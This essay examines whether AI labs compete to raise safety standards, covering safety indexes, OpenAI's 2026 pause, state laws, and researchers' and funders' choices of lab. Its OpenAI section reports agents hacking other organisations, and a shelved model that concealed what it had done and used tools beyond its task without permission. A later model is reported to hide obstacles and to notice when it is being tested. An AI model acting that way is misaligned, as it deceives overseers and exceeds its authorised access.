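The Future of Life Institute publishes a semiannual AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks, governance and preparation for existential threats. Krishan (2026) reported in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

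First place is relative to the other companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry again fell short on existential threats in the summer of 2026. In the same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules and may therefore choose demanding standards, but this would not explain the differences between companies.

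Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The twelve companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Few had stated a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or the capability at which they would stop development.

A company could have scored 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve frameworks, but the highest score was 35. In a strong race to the top, companies would copy those practices from each other, and the highest score should be close to 52. The gap suggests that the general form of the frameworks had spread much further than the details.

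### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is a better test than its documents, and it began badly. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents also hacked other organisations that summer, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 7 August, the company decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

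OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed down. For two weeks, it paused work on the models it intended to release at the stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also set up closer monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

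OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under new security rules and kept much of the rest paused. Whether this complied with its own halt rule depends on whether the new rules supplied the missing standard for Critical models, which was for OpenAI to decide. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, with stronger safeguards.

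OpenAI went further with the next version. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not follow instructions closely enough, tended to hide what it had or hadn't done, and used outside tools in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission.

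GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

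A simple race model would not predict this from a company close behind the leader. But the shelved model was also a worse product in some respects, since few businesses want an agent that conceals its mistakes and acts without permission. OpenAI still had a strong model to sell, as GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and the replacement arrived about six weeks after the start of the month in which the shelved model was due for release. The August pause is more impressive, because OpenAI said its new security measures came at great cost and delayed frontier research, and because customers would have noticed little benefit.

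Outside pressure probably contributed. TechSpot reported that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. In September, Altman and Amodei both joined a call for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). There is no sign that OpenAI slowed down because Anthropic had, and Anthropic's training delay came three months after OpenAI's pause.

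### What the laws require

Governments have begun to require parts of the frameworks by law. The American laws apply their main requirements to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new safety-focused lab would be exempt from most of them. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

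| Rule | Date | Main requirements | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The same choices |
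| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Much of the content that auditors will check |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Give regulators a framework and a report on each high-risk model, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Whether to sign, and how to define acceptable risk |

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code comes closest to a legal duty to stop, because a signatory must not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, though here too each company writes its own criteria.

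Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary account of best practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise reserves the company's Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. This separation gives a company some freedom to experiment with stricter rules, but it also lets the company weaken the voluntary document, including any promise to pause, without necessarily breaking the law.

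Penalties are small next to the rewards of leading the field. A first violation of the RAISE Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million. If the prize of 10 in the race example stood for $10 billion, it would take a penalty of $560 million to keep a lab careful when its rival was careful. The fines alone won't make a company give up a lead, but the comparison is crude because a violation could also bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter laws.

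The laws may do more by showing developers what their competitors are doing. At present, a rival near the frontier that publishes nothing can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others' protections. Required frameworks and incident reports make it harder for a company to disclose nothing, and an independent audit would be better evidence than a company's own description. The Illinois audits could therefore indirectly make Anthropic's conditional promise more demanding, if enough of the findings reach competitors.

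### When weak rules reduce safety

Some safety rules don't make AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine or law. The developer invests first, the specialist adds to its work, and they share the revenue.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 8, which the two firms split equally, and a firm that adds x units pays x². Each firm gains 4 from another unit, so it adds units until the marginal cost, 2x, reaches 4. Each firm therefore adds 2 units, the product has 4 units in total, and each firm earns a profit of 16 − 4 = 12.

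Now a law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 3.6 units of safety. The product already has 4, but the developer can now add none and leave the specialist to add all 3.6. The developer earns 4 × 3.6 = 14.4, more than before. The specialist pays 12.96 and keeps 1.44, which is still better than leaving the market. The law was meant to raise safety, but it has lowered it from 4 to 3.6.

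A stronger rule for both firms has the opposite effect. If the developer must provide at least 2.5 units and the finished product must have 5, each firm adds 2.5 and earns 20 − 6.25 = 13.75. Both earn more than they would with no rule, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of rule a commitment device.

In the model, the rule did not backfire when it applied only to the general-purpose developer, the kind of company that the California, New York and Illinois laws mainly address. The result is a reason for caution about laws that regulate hospitals or banks that use AI but not the developers. It is less useful for understanding competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the model has only one general-purpose developer and no race.

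### Anthropic's example or common pressure

The case for Anthropic's influence rests mostly on timing and design. Anthropic published its framework first, and the others share its unusual structure of capability thresholds tied to safeguards. Public concern about AI could have led to many other kinds of documents, such as ethical principles or promises to spend more on research, so it is unlikely that a dozen companies arrived at this structure separately.

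But the structure also came from Karnofsky and others outside Anthropic, who were developing this kind of policy in 2023 and wanted several developers to adopt it. OpenAI may have learned from the same people.

Governments were also pressing for safety commitments before Anthropic published its safety policy. In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, saying that the G7's later code of conduct was "built heavily upon" those commitments. Before its November 2023 summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and its list of recommended practices included "responsible capability scaling". By then Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, which officials and rivals could use as a model.

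The rush before the Paris summit is strong evidence of government influence. Meta and xAI had more than a year to follow Anthropic's example and did so only when a public deadline was about to pass. Anthropic might reply that governments spread its idea, as it had hoped they would. That seems a fair description of the Seoul commitments, but it means the "race to the top" depends less on competition than the name suggests.

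The evidence from after governments lost interest is harder to interpret. Kraus describes a broad retreat in 2025, when the Paris summit concentrated on economic opportunity and the United States and Britain removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Most frameworks survived, so companies had their own reasons to keep them or expected regulation to return. But developers also loosened their exceptions and backed away from some protocols, as one would expect if government pressure had been keeping the stricter parts in place.

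Anthropic and the researchers around it most likely supplied the design, while governments got most companies to adopt it. Larger developers adopted it for reasons other than losing support to Anthropic, which was still a small competitor in 2023. Anthropic also did not visibly lose support after they adopted it, the way a new party can lose votes when a large party takes up its issue. Anthropic's share of business spending rose for the next three years.

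A practice that no law yet requires would be a cleaner test of whether competition over safety spreads such practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If other developers start to do this voluntarily, with no summit or statute approaching, competition will deserve more of the credit. This example would differ from the one in 2023, however, because the practice would come from one of the two largest developers.

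## Where safety-minded researchers and funders put their support

Amodei's account of the race to the top relies partly on people who want to work for a careful developer. Many of them would prefer that nobody build very powerful AI for now. When they join or fund a leading lab anyway, their choice resembles a compromise vote. Some of them and their critics have published their reasons, which provide much better evidence about motives than the surveys of business customers do.

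### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He was unusually blunt about his new employer in a post explaining the move.

He puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's knowledge. He supports what he calls capability restraint: coordinated, enforceable limits on frontier development, up to an indefinite halt. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence now is that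 someone else may do it anyway.

In the earlier voting example, enforced restraint would be Carlsmith's candidate 1, Anthropic candidate 2 and a less careful developer candidate 3. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the field without Anthropic. Frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger from their own models, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expects these benefits to outweigh the company's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

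Carlsmith's choice also differs from a vote because he is joining Anthropic mainly to change what it makes, whereas a ballot adds to a candidate's total without changing the candidate's policies. He says he could be right to work there even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall, provided that his own work helped. The lab's viability still matters to this argument, since instructions for a model that hardly anyone used would have little effect.

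He takes several objections seriously. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he admits that he is adding to that concentration. He also worries that a salary and shares could bias his judgement, and plans to arrange his finances so that he can leave comfortably. He thinks that at some point Anthropic may have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

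### Samin's and Ellen's objections

Mikhail Samin argues that people like Carlsmith are wrong about their second choice. Apart from the dispute over broken promises, his main complaint is about Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic opposed letting the state penalise a company for poor precautions before harm had occurred or become imminent, and opposed creating a state agency to set and enforce standards. By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three, but the company never formally endorsed the bill.

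Anthropic's stated reason was that the field was too young to have established best practices. An employee at one of the labs, who supported the bill, argued more narrowly that a law should require every developer to have a safety policy, but that locking the thinking of 2023 into its details would have been a serious mistake. That argument is reasonable, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld its endorsement after getting most of what it wanted.

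Samin wants people at Anthropic to stop making the models more capable, because he thinks the company's participation brings disaster closer and makes it more likely. He does not ask everyone to leave, and he has no strong view about alignment research there. He also asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them quit. Any compromise voter could use this test, because without it a supporter can excuse each new concession by pointing to a worse lab.

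Remmelt Ellen, another critic, thinks Anthropic's founders helped create the race that is said to justify Anthropic as the lesser evil. Several of them had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that someone else would soon build such models anyway. Ellen doubts this, because Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies also waited. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he assigns much of the responsibility to Amodei's group.

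Ellen also sees a repeating pattern. Safety-minded donors backed DeepMind, which came to depend on Google. People who distrusted DeepMind founded OpenAI, which came to depend on Microsoft, and people who distrusted OpenAI founded Anthropic, which took billions from Amazon. Unlike a vote for the lesser evil in an election, support for a safer AI lab can add another competitor, which may make the others hurry.

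Ellen presents his essay as a one-sided case. It offers good evidence that Amodei's group sped up the field, since GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. But nobody knows how long Google would have waited, so the evidence about how much time was lost is weak.

Some people refuse to support a lesser evil. One participant in an online debate about Anthropic argued that nobody should race to build something that could kill everyone, just as nobody should commit one murder to prevent two others. Someone who follows this rule has no compromising incentive, however bad the alternative looks. The French voters who turned out only when they had a candidate they liked behaved similarly.

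### Fifteen per cent or thirty

Another participant in that debate asked what follows if someone at Anthropic thinks disaster is 15 per cent likely if Anthropic builds AGI first and 30 per cent likely if another company does. The difference looks like a strong reason to help Anthropic, but a supporter doesn't get to choose between 15 and 30. If p is the chance that Anthropic comes first, the overall risk is

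0.15p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 − 0.15p.

With p at 0.4, the risk is 24 per cent. An engineer who raises p by 0.001 lowers the risk by 0.015 percentage points, a thousandth of the original difference. With about 8 billion people alive, that is still 1.2 million lives saved in expectation, which helps explain why someone who accepts these numbers might feel obliged to join.

A third participant objected that being first may not determine the outcome, because other companies can still build AGI. If Anthropic and one rival both eventually build it, and each independently brings its own risk, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, so the risk is 40.5 per cent whichever goes first. Anthropic's lead helps only if it changes what happens afterwards, for example by shaping regulation or showing others a safer method. If there is an even chance that the first lab determines the outcome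 this way, the engineer's contribution falls by half.

Acceleration can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose each year of delay would cut the risk by 2 percentage points by giving researchers longer to prepare. The engineer's 0.015-point reduction then equals the effect of 0.0075 years of delay, or just under three days. If her work brings AGI forward by more than that, she has made disaster more likely.

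| What one person does | Change in the risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Raises Anthropic's chance of being first by 0.1 points | −0.015 points |
| The same, with an even chance that being first settles the outcome | −0.0075 points |
| The same as in the top row, but also brings AGI forward by a week | +0.023 points |
| Cuts the risk from Anthropic's own AGI from 15 to 14.9 per cent | −0.04 points |
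| Raises the chance of an effective pause by 0.1 points | −0.019 points |

The same reasoning applies to the whole company. If Anthropic's existence gave it a 40 per cent chance of being first instead of none, it would lower the risk by 6 points, the same benefit as three years of delay. Ellen guessed that OpenAI had sped up AI development by "at least a few years". If Anthropic had sped it up as much, most or all of that benefit would be gone.

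The fourth row represents the kind of safety work Carlsmith hopes to do. This work helps only if Anthropic comes first, so the 0.1-point improvement shrinks to 0.04, but it doesn't have to speed anything up. This is roughly where Samin and Carlsmith come closest to agreeing, because Samin objects much more to capability research than to alignment research.

All these results depend on the 15-point gap between the labs. If competition pushed Anthropic towards its rivals' practices until its figure was 25 per cent, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and helping it to win would be worth a third as much. Someone who joined because of the gap should therefore care a great deal about whether the lab conforms.

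### Campaigning for a pause instead

The forum example has two possible winners, but a researcher can also work for rules that stop or slow everyone. The last row of the table covers the case where an effective pause would cut the risk from 24 to 5 per cent. In that case, campaigning for a pause does more good than the engineer's job if it raises the chance of one by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Nobody knows whether one person can do this, and it depends on how many others are trying.

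This choice closely resembles voting in an election. If most people who favour restraint think it is hopeless, they will join labs, and the campaign for restraint will lack the expert supporters who might have made it credible. Their belief then comes true, as beliefs about whether a candidate can win can. A change in expectations could have the opposite effect just as quickly.

Restraint looked less hopeless by late 2026. Amodei had proposed legislation, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had asked developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Samin's earlier complaint that Anthropic didn't loudly call for an industry-wide slowdown is now somewhat weaker.

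Unlike a voter, who has to choose between her favourite and the compromise, a lab employee may be able to help both. Carlsmith argues that a company can promote restraint by supporting regulation and publishing evidence of danger. Critics answer that companies have strong incentives to resist limits on themselves. The proposals from Amodei and Altman fit Carlsmith's view better than the critics', at least until there is a binding limit that would hurt their companies. It is unclear whether safety-minded employees had much influence on either proposal.

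### Safe Superintelligence

Some researchers have started their own labs rather than choose between the leading ones. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers and product launches could not distract it.

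Investors, including Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, accepted these terms and by April 2025 valued SSI at $32 billion (MT Newswires' *Market Chatter*, 2025). In July 2026 Nvidia invested again and agreed to supply enough computing systems to increase SSI's capacity about tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, the staff at more than 50 and the total raised at $7 billion, which works out to up to $140 million per employee.

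Gross, one of SSI's founders, left in 2025 for Meta, which had tried to buy the company. Sutskever is now chief executive and Levy is president, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*.

Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors in SSI were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and one of them said that a language model was days away. By 14 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had still released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). In a separate forecast, FutureSearch gave a 42 per cent chance that SSI would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

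So far SSI has kept to its founding plan. Buying much more computing power makes it look more like the leading labs, but its founders always intended to scale up once they had something worth scaling. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it has reached that point. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its research is unusually safe, because it publishes nothing.

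SSI shows that a lab can be viable without customers, benchmark scores or a public ranking. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it had gained rare access to SSI's research before it invested, so it could judge the lab for itself. Nvidia also stood to gain from investing because SSI will spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. SSI's investors probably think it could win, and FutureSearch considers it the most credible challenger among the new labs founded by well-known researchers. The case therefore doesn't show that a lab can keep its supporters after it stops looking viable.

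### LawZero and Conjecture

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He made it a non-profit to protect its research from commercial pressure. It began with a staff of more than 15 and about $30 million from donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

LawZero plans to build Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Other developers could use it to check their own agents, for example by blocking an action if Scientist AI gave it too high a probability of causing harm. LawZero doesn't aim to build the most capable agent itself.

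A lab that aims to have larger developers adopt its methods has little reason to conform, because it doesn't need anyone to believe it will win a race. It can have influence in the same way a small party does when a large one enacts its policy. Donors may still drop the lab if they come to think no larger developer will adopt its methods, but they would be judging its usefulness rather than its place in the field.

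Conjecture had to raise money from investors. Connor Leahy started the company in London in 2022 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. He had earlier helped found a volunteer group that built open versions of models like GPT-3. By mid-2023 Conjecture had raised about $10 million, while Anthropic was telling investors that it needed $1 billion over 18 months to build its next frontier model.

Conjecture first concentrated on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. In 2023 it turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI from parts whose reasoning people could follow. Lee Sharkey, one of its interpretability researchers, left that year and co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Leahy spent increasing time arguing in public that governments should stop the race to superintelligence.

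Conjecture's budget was too small to compete at the frontier, so it changed its plans, but it moved away from the leaders' practices. This is evidence of a high cost of entry rather than of supporters deserting the company, which never had the backing of a serious contender.

### OpenAI's need for capital

Elon Musk's departure from OpenAI is the best example of a funder leaving because a lab seemed unable to win. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that would pursue AI for everyone's benefit, free from "a need to generate financial return". Google and DeepMind were far ahead of it. According to OpenAI, its leaders and Musk, its main donor, agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, but Musk wanted majority ownership and control, and he withheld his funding during the argument. Another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries.

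Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. In an email that December, which OpenAI later published, he wrote that without a dramatic change in resources, its chance of remaining relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%," and that it needed billions of dollars a year. This is very close to a voter deserting a preferred candidate who seems unable to win, since Musk still said he wished that OpenAI could succeed. But doubts about its chances were probably only part of his reason for leaving, because he had also failed to get control of it. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish during a legal dispute with him, so they may not show all his reasons.

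In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. It gave the same reason as Musk, that it would need billions for computing power and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The search for capital affected the research too. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Bill Gates was the one holdout among Microsoft's leaders, and he wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about science. OpenAI staff trained a larger version of GPT-2 with this in mind and showed it to him in April 2019. The demonstration changed his mind just enough for Microsoft's investment to go through.

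In December 2024, OpenAI said that large investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It restructured again in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as shareholders, and removing the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

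Suppose the old limits had allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but would get $2.6 trillion from a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now get $260 billion. The change costs the non-profit most if OpenAI wins something like the single prize in the race models.

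OpenAI conformed both times, in that it exchanged an unusual structure for a more ordinary one to satisfy funders. In 2019 it feared it would otherwise fall out of contention, which fits the account of a small contender under pressure. In 2025 it was one of the leaders, and investors were eager to back it but were bargaining over terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. Political candidates in Fey's model withdraw for the same reason. OpenAI has never treated Anthropic as such a project.

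### Anthropic's shareholders and its trust

Anthropic's first large investors included people who cared about AI safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Their money helped the company become a contender. After Amazon invested $8 billion, the company no longer needed the original backers' money or approval.

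Amodei has acknowledged the risk in this. In a 2025 message to staff about possible investment from the Gulf states, he wrote that the hope of further money could give such investors "some soft power". He proposed to take what Anthropic could get without conditions and refuse if the investors asked for more. Samin doubts Anthropic would refuse, because he believes Amazon's interests had already influenced Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047.

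Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest offering on record. The new shareholders bought about 5 per cent of the company, which was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Tallinn's round had raised less than a sixth of 1 per cent as much as the offering.

Cash on this scale makes Anthropic less dependent on further funding from any one investor. Public shareholders can sell within seconds if they think caution will make the company lose, but they sell to other investors, and Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised. A falling share price would still make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares. It would also reduce the wealth of employees who own shares, who may then become less willing to support a pause. Carlsmith's plan to stay financially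 able to leave was a sensible precaution.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its founding certificate gives its purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Samin points out that stopping AI development would be awkward for a company whose purpose is to develop AI.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect this purpose from investors. A reader of Carlsmith's post wrote that the trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, so investors alone could not dismiss Amodei for slowing down. But the reader also thought that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules and then replace the board. The 5 per cent stake sold in November is much too small to do that on its own.

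Critics worry more about how the trust uses its power. Ellen notes that its choices for the board included Reed Hastings of Netflix and the software executive Jay Kreps, whom Anthropic praised for their experience building large companies. Neither is known for work on AI safety. Observers will learn more about the trust's independence from its first refusal to approve a Risk Report than from its formal rules.

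### How much one supporter counts

Researchers usually have to pick one lab, but funders can divide their money, as Alphabet does by owning shares in both Anthropic and SSI. Funders therefore have much less reason to desert a small lab.

Individuals also differ far more in influence than voters do. One participant in the debate about Anthropic argued that small teams with ideas that were unpopular at the time made many of the field's breakthroughs. On this view, the history of language models would have been very different if Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT, had chosen another subject. Another participant had quit capability research about ten years earlier and could not tell whether quitting had made any difference. That experience is probably more typical, but a lab may gain more from one researcher like Radford than from hundreds of ordinary recruits.

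In some respects, small labs are sturdier than small parties. Suppose 2,000 researchers care mainly about safety and 99 per cent of them choose the leading developers. The remaining 20 would be too few to win a seat on any council, but they would outnumber the staff Bengio started LawZero with, and two or three donors could pay them. They could not train a frontier model, because that would take billions of dollars, and very few people have ever persuaded investors to provide that much without a product to sell.
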